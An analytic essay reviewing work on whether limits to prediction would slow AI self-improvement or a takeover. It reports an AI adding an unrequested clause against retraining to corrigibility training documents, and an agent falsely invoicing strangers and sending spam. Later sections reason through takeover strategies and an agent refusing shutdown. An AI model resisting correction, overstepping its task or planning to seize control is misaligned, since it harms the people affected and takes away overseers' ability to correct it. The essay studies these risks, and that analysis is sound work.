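A limit on intelligence does little to slow a system that is still far below it. Let effort equal I, and let recalcitrance be 1/(1 − I/K), which becomes infinite as I approaches a limit K. Then

dI/dt = I(1 − I/K).

If the system starts at 1 and its limit, K, is 2, it is still just below 2 at t = 5. If K is 1,000, it reaches 129 by then. If K is a million, it reaches 148, almost exactly what it would reach with no limit. Recalcitrance becomes infinite in all three cases, so we can't infer from that whether an explosion comes first. We would need to know how far the limit is above human skill, which Benthall does not estimate.

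A better algorithm can make a computation far faster on the same hardware, as Song and Grochow's method for coarse-graining cellular automata showed. Few problems leave so much room for speedup, but nobody knows how much remains in the methods used to train AI.

The prior matters less than its infinite recalcitrance suggests, because data can make up for a poor one. The limit on Emmy's total forecasting loss showed this. Only an extremely bad prior would do lasting harm. Engineers also change something like a prior whenever they redesign a neural network, and they use data to test whether the change helped.

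This leaves hardware and data, which an AI company can buy or collect. An AI with money and an internet connection could do the same. Benthall accepts this, and claims only that an intelligence explosion would be curtailed if hardware and data became increasingly hard to get. In his abstract he rejects the possibility of a superintelligence destroying humanity in this way, but in his closing discussion he rightly concedes that the argument is not decisive.

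### How much could an AI learn from existing records?

Kaj Sotala reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*. He agrees that prediction has limits but sees no reason for them to be near the human level. Human brains are limited by factors such as the width of the birth canal, the energy that neurons use and the speed of their signals. These factors are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ended at the human level.

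Sotala cites a long-running American study of more than 5,000 exceptionally able people as evidence that the benefits of greater ability haven't run out. Within the top 1% in ability, 7.5% of the most able quarter had earned patents, compared with 3.8% of the least able quarter. This counts against a plateau within the human range, but it doesn't show what happens far beyond that range.

Sotala argues that an AI could learn a lot from records, in reply to other writers who had argued that it would learn slowly because it would have to interact with the world. Chess players, for example, spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. They guess a grandmaster's next move, look it up and work out what they missed. An AI could learn about people similarly, by predicting the next message in an online conversation and checking its guess. Mathematics and software security require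 little contact with the world, while physics would probably require new experiments.

Sotala concludes that limits on prediction hardly constrain AI in practice, and that an AI might go from modest abilities to taking over the world in days or weeks. That timescale is weakly supported. He found no proof that takeoff must be slow, but that isn't evidence that it would be fast. Records also can't answer every question, since they often don't show which of two things causes the other.

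AI research falls somewhere between chess and physics. Nobody can calculate from known rules how well a new kind of neural network will learn, so researchers have to train it and see. But a small test may take only hours, and it produces a score. The research on human experts that Sotala reviews finds that people develop skill where feedback is quick and clear, as in weather forecasting, and much less where it is not, as in intelligence analysis. By that standard, much of AI research is a good subject for a machine to learn. An AI also doesn't need to predict next month's weather or an election ten years away to find a better training method.

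### Has AI research sped up?

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

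The estimate depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this could be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers", so outsiders have to take some of the conclusion on trust. Feedback is also clearest on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work.

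The acceleration surprised some people who study AI closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Further changes may therefore be harder to detect.

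### Do experiments hold AI research back?

AI companies run experiments because their researchers can't predict which ideas will work, and those experiments require computing power. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that this requirement will restrain AI that does AI research. Faster engineers can write and debug a test in hours instead of days, but running it still takes computer time, electricity and clean data.

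*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how strong the restraint has been. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She measures a model's capability by its effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add. If each used to supply half of the growth, and the total growth rate doubles while training compute grows as before, the contribution from algorithms has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total rate. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

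Cotra then assumes that algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labour × computing for experiments).

Without extra computing power, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so one guess is higher, at about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI has made them about twelve times as productive.

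The agreement between ten and twelve is encouraging but not strong evidence, since people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but their tasks had taken 19% longer. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the programmers' mistake shows why a staff survey can't settle the question.

If Cotra is right, Bostrom's equation describes what has happened quite well. If effort is measured as labour, a tenfold increase has only doubled the speed of progress, so recalcitrance is about five times what it would otherwise have been. Benthall was right to expect recalcitrance to rise, but effort rose faster, so progress still accelerated.

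Cotra's square-root formula has no ceiling, because a hundred times the labour always gives ten times the progress. Other assumptions do produce a ceiling. For example, if half the time needed for each advance goes on people's work and half on waiting for experiments, making the work ten times faster cuts the total time to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of what it was, a speed-up of 1.8. Even infinitely fast work could not raise the speed-up above 2. If Anthropic's algorithms really are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, this ceiling does not apply, so either waiting took up less than half the time, or Anthropic now runs more experiments or learns more from each one.

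In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. One version of their analysis implied that labour is an easy substitute. Another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that companies need both together. The data available then were not enough to settle the question.

Better judgement about which ideas to test can save some computing. If one idea in 20 works, researchers need 20 tests on average to find a good one. If an AI discarded enough bad ideas that one in five of the rest worked, the average would fall to five. The AI would only need to rank the ideas, not predict exact test results. Ranking is harder when a method works in small tests but fails in a large model, because a reliable test then takes a lot of computing.

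Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit for the acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, or ten times as fast if computing also increases tenfold. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50% when the added computing is counted separately.

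According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli is talking about the compute used for experiments. If he is right, further acceleration depends more on chip factories and power stations, which take years to build. Governments could then slow AI research by restricting its access to compute.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It may be right, but outsiders can't check because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive, and it rests on one year of faster progress at one company. Still, O'Shei's argument shows only that computing makes AI research slower than it would otherwise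 be, not that the pace will stop rising.

Developers can also slow self-improvement deliberately. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that it limited what its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, learned about some kinds of AI research. In areas such as improving language model architecture, they perform about as well as the earlier Opus 5.5. These limits would last only as long as Anthropic and its competitors wanted them to.

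### Would an AI hesitate to build its successor?

An AI with long-term goals has its own reason to improve itself slowly, because a more capable successor with different values might undo its work. The AI can't foresee what a more intelligent agent will do (the problem of Vingean reflection), so it would have to be fairly sure of the successor's values before building it.

The better an AI expects to do without a successor, the more confident it must be that a successor would share its values before building one. Suppose it expects to achieve 10 units of what it values without a successor, 100 with a successor that shares its values, and none with one that doesn't. It should build the successor if the chance of shared values is above 10%. If it expects 60 units without a successor, the chance must be above 60%. Competition could greatly lower this threshold. If a rival is about to build something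 more powerful anyway, carrying on alone may be worth only 2 units, and a chance of just over 2% is then enough.

The risk also builds up over generations. If each successor has a 95% chance of keeping its predecessor's values, the chance that the original values last through ten handovers is only about 60%.

Developers can't yet pass on values reliably. Alignment training is supposed to give a model the values its developers intend, but it "often generalizes poorly", according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models. Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also warns that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less effective way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems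 without writing its reasoning down.

An AI using today's methods would have the same difficulties with its successor. They are also difficulties of prediction, because the successor might pass every test and still behave differently in a situation nobody had tested. No quick score can rule this out, so doubling the pace of progress on well-specified tasks may speed up work on this problem much less.

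Even so, doubts about a successor might not slow takeoff much. An AI could make itself more capable in ways that are less likely to change its values, such as running on faster chips, making more copies of itself or writing better tools. It could also work on the alignment problem first, and if it were already far better than people at research, the delay might be short. An AI that cared only about its current task, or was content with whatever values its developers chose, would not have this reason to hesitate. For now, people decide whether to train the next model, and they have continued to do so even though they also don't know exactly what it will value.

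There is little evidence about how real systems behave when they help shape other models. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help write training documents that would make a model more corrigible, meaning more willing to let people correct or retrain it. Claude added an unrequested clause allowing a model to refuse to carry out "with its own hands" a change it finds abhorrent. The training then failed to make the model accept objectionable retraining, although the same method implanted other unusual beliefs.

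This is one user's anecdote, and it doesn't show why Claude added the clause. Claude may have been protecting a value, or it may have just copied a common phrase about conscience. Claude's own explanation can't settle this because, as Breunig argues, a model's apology is not evidence of anything. Either way, the clause went into the training documents, and Lundqvist noticed it only after the experiment had failed.

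## Would a superintelligence with limited foresight still overpower people?

Even a slow takeoff could end with an agent far more capable than any person. If that agent tried to take control of the world, its chances would depend partly on how much room there is to outperform people at the tasks that decide the outcome. If people were already close to the best possible performance at those tasks, they would be at little disadvantage.

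### Three games

AI Impacts uses three games to show how much headroom can vary. Tic-tac-toe has none, because almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw. Chess has plenty, as programs have been better than the best people since 1997. Pinball has little because even the best possible play is limited, as nobody can plan a shot that will bounce off the disks more than a few times.

A takeover would involve tasks of all these kinds. Breaking into a computer network is more like chess, while predicting how a war will stand in its third year is more like pinball. The difficulty of a task also depends on how we describe it. Nobody can predict the thirtieth bounce in pinball, but an expert can still score points by keeping the ball away from the disks. Taking control is like scoring points, because many different sequences of events would achieve it and the agent doesn't have to know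 in advance which one will happen.

AI Impacts also asks how steeply skill rises with intelligence. An agent only slightly more intelligent than people could already be dangerous if the rise is steep, but if it is gradual, a high ceiling on skill would matter only once agents were vastly more intelligent.

### Can an agent talk its way out of a box?

AI Impacts calls it ridiculous to imagine an AI killing everyone through a long chain of planned events, because somewhere along the chain the plan will depend on something chaotic. In one such story, an AI that can talk to only one person says something that slightly changes her tone of voice with the next person she meets. This sets off events too complicated for any human to follow, which end with tiny factories building the weapons. Even if the agent could predict each link with 90% confidence, a chain of 30 links would work only about 4%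 of the time. AI Impacts adds that few people's worries about AI depend on this kind of story.

A more serious worry is that an agent could model a person well enough to control her directly. It might simulate her brain, try thousands of sentences on the simulation, and say the one that worked best. If the relevant parts of her brain are chaotic, the simulation will soon stop matching her. The evidence for chaos is good for single nerve cells but weak for the whole brain. AI Impacts thinks chaos would also make it harder to find images or phrases that reliably trigger a particular response. Chaos would also weaken an exotic threat by the AI to torture simulated copies of you unless you obey, because the threat works only if the copies are so good that you can't tell whether you are one of them.

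AI Impacts doubts that a detailed brain simulation would predict people better than imagining oneself in their place, and compares the simulation to a weather model run too far ahead. But forecasters can still get some use from such a model by shrinking its predictions towards the average, and an agent could do the same with a brain simulation.

Persuasion also doesn't require an exact forecast. Suppose a message persuades only one person in a hundred, and nobody can predict which one. An agent that sends it to 1,000 people is almost certain to persuade somebody. Swindlers work this way without simulating anyone's brain. Unpredictability protects people better when a plan needs the help of one particular person, such as the guard on duty, than when any of thousands would do. Even with one particular person, an agent that can keep talking to her can adjust to her replies.

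AI Impacts proposes testing how far manipulation can go by looking at the most effective brainwashing people have done to one another. It had not done this when it wrote, but it thinks the limit may be fairly low.

### People with AI tools against an AI with a plan

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue more broadly that superior intelligence would not be enough for a takeover. They call a goal short-term or long-term depending on how soon anyone can judge the result. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Choosing a company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it.

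Barak and Edelman claim that intelligence brings diminishing returns as the horizon grows. If one pinball player can predict three bounces and another can predict twelve, both can predict the second bounce and neither can predict the thirtieth. The better predictor has an advantage only in between, such as on the eighth bounce. Barak and Edelman expect AI to have a similar "sweet spot" and to help much less with decisions beyond it.

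Barak and Edelman also argue that people facing a long-term AI would have help from short-term AI systems that could write software, find security flaws and design machines. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human could follow the reasoning. The AI chief executive might choose a strategy as hard to explain as a queen sacrifice in chess, which works because the player has a good answer to every reply. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies are worth much in a world where so many replies are unpredictable.

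They say a long-term AI could take over only if it were more powerful than people with these tools, and they think people could probably match it. Engineers might extract the useful parts of a long-term AI and run them without its goals. People could also use ideas they would never have had themselves, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it.

Barak and Edelman support this with an analogy to computers. Any computer above a low threshold of complexity can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. They think humanity passed a similar threshold long ago, and that its achievements now depend more on shared knowledge and resources than on how clever any individual is. But being able to finish a computation eventually is not much use in a contest. A person with enough paper could work out Deep Blue's next move, but would lose the game because the calculation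 would take too long.

AI Impacts agrees with part of the argument, but objects that it matters how chaotic a system is, not only how far ahead the agent looks. The orbits of the planets, for example, are predictable for millions of years. It adds that good rules of thumb for a chaotic system can be very hard to discover, so the best possible performance may still take great skill. It concludes that the gap between people and a superintelligence may be smaller than expected, but that the argument doesn't show it is close to zero. It thinks people with narrow AI tools probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence.

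The history of chess is also some evidence against Barak and Edelman's view. They mention in a footnote that teams of a human and a program consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. There seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer contributes anything. Chess is a short-term task by their definition, so this doesn't refute them, but it does show that a partnership can be the strongest player for years and then be surpassed.

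### Swedish army tests

Barak and Edelman support their claim with Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests, grouped by the jobs the men later held. The scale runs from 1 to 9.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
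| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

People who set long-term strategy score above average on cognitive tests, but lower than doctors and lawyers. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

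But leaders also need other qualities, and few people are outstanding in several ways. If companies give up some intelligence to get more charisma, as AI Impacts suggests, their chief executives will have moderate test scores even if intelligence is very useful in the job.

A larger study, *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018), supports this, using the same kind of army records for 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom became chief executives. It estimated the weight of each of three traits in getting the job: 58% for noncognitive ability (a psychologist's rating of qualities such as persistence, independence and emotional stability), 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height. The median head of a large company scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% in noncognitive ability, and was in the top 5% on the weighted total.

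We can use these weights to check Barak and Edelman's inference. Suppose companies chose purely on the weighted total, and suppose the three traits were independent. A man who just made the top 5% would be 1.645 standard deviations above the mean on the total. On average, his cognitive ability would be

1.645 × 0.31 / √(0.58² + 0.31² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.76

standard deviations above the mean. The figure in the table for heads of large firms is 0.85. In this calculation, every extra point of cognitive ability is worth as much as the one before. A moderate average score is therefore what we should expect even without any diminishing returns.

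Adams and colleagues also found that all three traits rise almost in a straight line with company size and the chief executive's pay, which is evidence against a plateau. The relationship is loose, though. For every large-company chief executive, there were more than a hundred managers who had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive and never got such a job. Barak and Edelman are right that intelligence is only one of the things that make a leader. But an AI might also have persistence and a steady temperament, and a comparison among Swedish men can't show what happens far beyond the human range.

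Jobs also probably don't divide as neatly as the argument requires. A reader of the essay pointed out that scientists follow research programmes that take decades to produce results, while many companies focus mainly on the next quarter.

### How AI agents have done since

Barak and Edelman accepted for the sake of argument that long-term AI was possible, but saw an obstacle to training it. In reinforcement learning, an agent rewarded only at the end of a task learns nothing until it gets there. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 60% of attempts get through 10 steps but only 0.6% get through 100. They therefore expected developers to train powerful systems mostly on short tasks, and thought AI would be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

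Developers have since used reinforcement learning well beyond games, and the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this progress by measuring how long human experts take on tasks that an agent completes half the time. This measures how much work an agent can complete rather than how far ahead it can foresee. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, so a long programming job can be a series of short-term goals.

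Agents have also become better at running simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, describes a harder test from Princeton University called CEO-Bench. The model gets $1 million and runs a simulated start-up for 500 days, setting prices and budgets each week. It has to infer the tastes of 26 customer groups from sales, complaints and cancellations. Most models ended with less than they started with, but Claude Fable 5 survived both of its runs and ended the better one with $47 million. It could correct its strategy every week, so it didn't need to foresee all 500 days at the start.

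AI agents have done much worse with real businesses. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible, and after 72 hours they had earned nothing. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* let newer models start their own businesses, including one called Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales and lost $503. In Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), three models ran five businesses each, and all fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra spent little, sold nothing and came first with an average loss of $89.

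These results fit the expectation that AI would make a better engineer than chief executive. But they are weak evidence about long-term strategy, since few people could make a new business profitable in three days. Today's ranking also may not hold in the future. Barak (2026) himself writes in *State of AI safety* that AI capabilities have continued to improve exponentially.

None of these tests set people with AI tools against an AI working alone, the comparison that matters for the argument. A 2024 experiment at the University of Cambridge came a little closer by comparing AI with people in a business simulation that had 344 participants. Lleshi (2024), in *AI Can Outperform Executives, But Can't Replace Them*, reports that AI could do better than human chief executives but couldn't cope with unpredictable events. That would support Barak and Edelman if it held for current models, but the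 models of 2024 were far less capable.

### Chaos has not stopped people from planning

A common reply to arguments from chaos is that if chaotic systems made it impossible for an agent to plan, people couldn't plan either. Yet people grow enough food for the winter without being able to predict next month's weather, and they have landed on the Moon. Whatever allowed them to do this would also be available to a superintelligence.

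People are still making discoveries at such a rate that it is hard to believe they have already found nearly all the regularities there are, leaving a superintelligence only noise to study. Any argument that they have would also need to leave room for everything people will discover in the future. However, showing that planning is possible does not show how much better than human planning it can get, so AI Impacts' more modest conclusion is unaffected.

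A capable planner can also choose what its plan depends on. Suppose a plan has three stages, and the agent has three independent ways to complete each stage, each with a 70% chance of working. The plan then succeeds about 92% of the time, compared with 4% for the chain of 30 links, even though the agent doesn't know which methods will work. The 92% figure would be lower if one failed attempt put people on their guard against the others. Money, computing power and extra copies of itself would help the agent in almost any future, so it could start collecting them without a detailed forecast.

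Some ways of controlling people need very little prediction. Locking a person in a cell makes it easy to predict where they will be tomorrow, even if what they will say is still hard to predict. An agent that found people's reactions too unpredictable would have a reason to restrict what they could do instead of trying to persuade them. So the unpredictability of human brains may limit an agent's ability to manipulate people without much reducing its ability to control them by force.

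### Small advantages

A contest depends on relative skill, so even if nobody can see more than a few moves ahead, an agent that sees slightly further than its opponents has the advantage. Suppose an agent competes with people over a long series of separate decisions and has a 52% chance of coming out ahead in each. Its chance of winning more than half is about 62% over 100 decisions, 89% over 1,000, and nearly 100% over 10,000. An agent that can make many more decisions than people in the same time, and in more places at once, would turn a slight edge into a reliable one much sooner.

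Advantages can also compound. If an agent's investments grew by 10% a year and everyone else's by 7%, the agent's fund would be worth twice as much after 25 years as a rival's that started at the same size. The agent would never need to predict anything 25 years ahead. This is a problem for Barak and Edelman's argument, because an agent could dominate in the long run using only the medium-range skills that they expect AI to have.

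These calculations assume that no single decision settles the outcome and that people don't learn from their losses. Both assumptions could fail, particularly early on. An agent that people can still switch off might lose everything through one mistake, so relying on a 62% chance would be risky. People would also have their own AI systems, which would reduce the agent's advantage and could remove it if those systems were nearly as capable and really on people's side.

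Uncertainty could deter a superintelligent agent from attempting a takeover. Suppose the agent values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation with people at 40. It should attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 40%. Anything that makes the outcome harder to predict could keep its estimate below that level, as long as the agent knows how uncertain it is. An overconfident agent might try anyway and fail, as leaders have often done in wars they expected to win quickly. Even a failed takeover could kill many people.

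### Harm from an agent with good aims

Limited foresight may be more dangerous in an agent that is trying to help. In 1958 the Chinese government told people to kill sparrows to protect grain from them. Sparrows also eat insects that attack crops, and without them the insects multiplied. By the time the government took sparrows off its list of pests in 1960, the country was in a famine that the loss of sparrows had probably made worse. The government had the power to change the countryside on a huge scale but understood too little about what would follow.

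A superintelligence would have known that sparrows eat insects as well as grain. But it would also attempt things that no government could, and it would not have seen some of their effects before. Suppose it were a tenth as likely as people to overlook a serious side effect, but acted on a thousand times the scale. If harm grew in proportion to scale, the expected harm would be 100 times as great. It would also have more opportunities to make a mistake. If each major action carried an independent 0.1% chance of a serious oversight, the chance of at least one in 1,000 actions would be about 63%.

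Putting one agent in charge of everything also creates the danger that a single mistake will do harm everywhere at once. Suppose 1,000 districts each choose a way to control pests, and each choice has a 1% chance of ruining the harvest. If the districts choose independently, about ten harvests fail in a typical year, and the other districts can send food. If one agent makes the same choice for all of them, there is a 1% chance that every harvest fails. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the single agent's choice could cause a famine in which no district has food to send.

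AI agents already harm people while pursuing ordinary goals. In the Bottleneck Labs test, an agent built on Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that the providers blocked it. It then used a payment service to bill strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Another agent collected about 780 addresses of job seekers and sent them spam. Qwen may not have foreseen being blocked, but the false invoices were not a failure of foresight, because billing people for nothing is wrong whatever happens next. The researchers voided the invoices at once. They could do this because the agents were weak and the harm was reversible.

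An agent planning a takeover can drop any plan that depends on something it can't predict, whether because of chaos or ignorance, so limited foresight leaves it with fewer options and perhaps less confidence. An agent with good aims can still do harm by accident, because it can drop a plan over an unpredictable effect only if it has thought of that effect. The sparrow campaign failed because of an effect its planners had ignored.

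A hostile agent and an accident also call for different precautions. Barak and Edelman recommend putting more effort into prevention, such as software that engineers have proved secure, and into deterrence. Both could work against a hostile agent whatever its goals, but they would do little about an accident, because people would have given the agent permission to act and it would expect to do good. Trying a policy in one district first would help more, and a well-meaning agent has good reason to agree to that and to listen to warnings.

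A superintelligence with limited foresight might still refuse to stop a project when people ask it to. If it is confident that the project will save lives, it will also expect people to die if the project is interrupted, and both beliefs may rest on the same mistaken forecast. If people could not overrule the agent, it would then keep doing harm until it noticed the mistake itself. To the people trying to stop it, this might look much like a takeover, even though the agent had never wanted power for its own sake.
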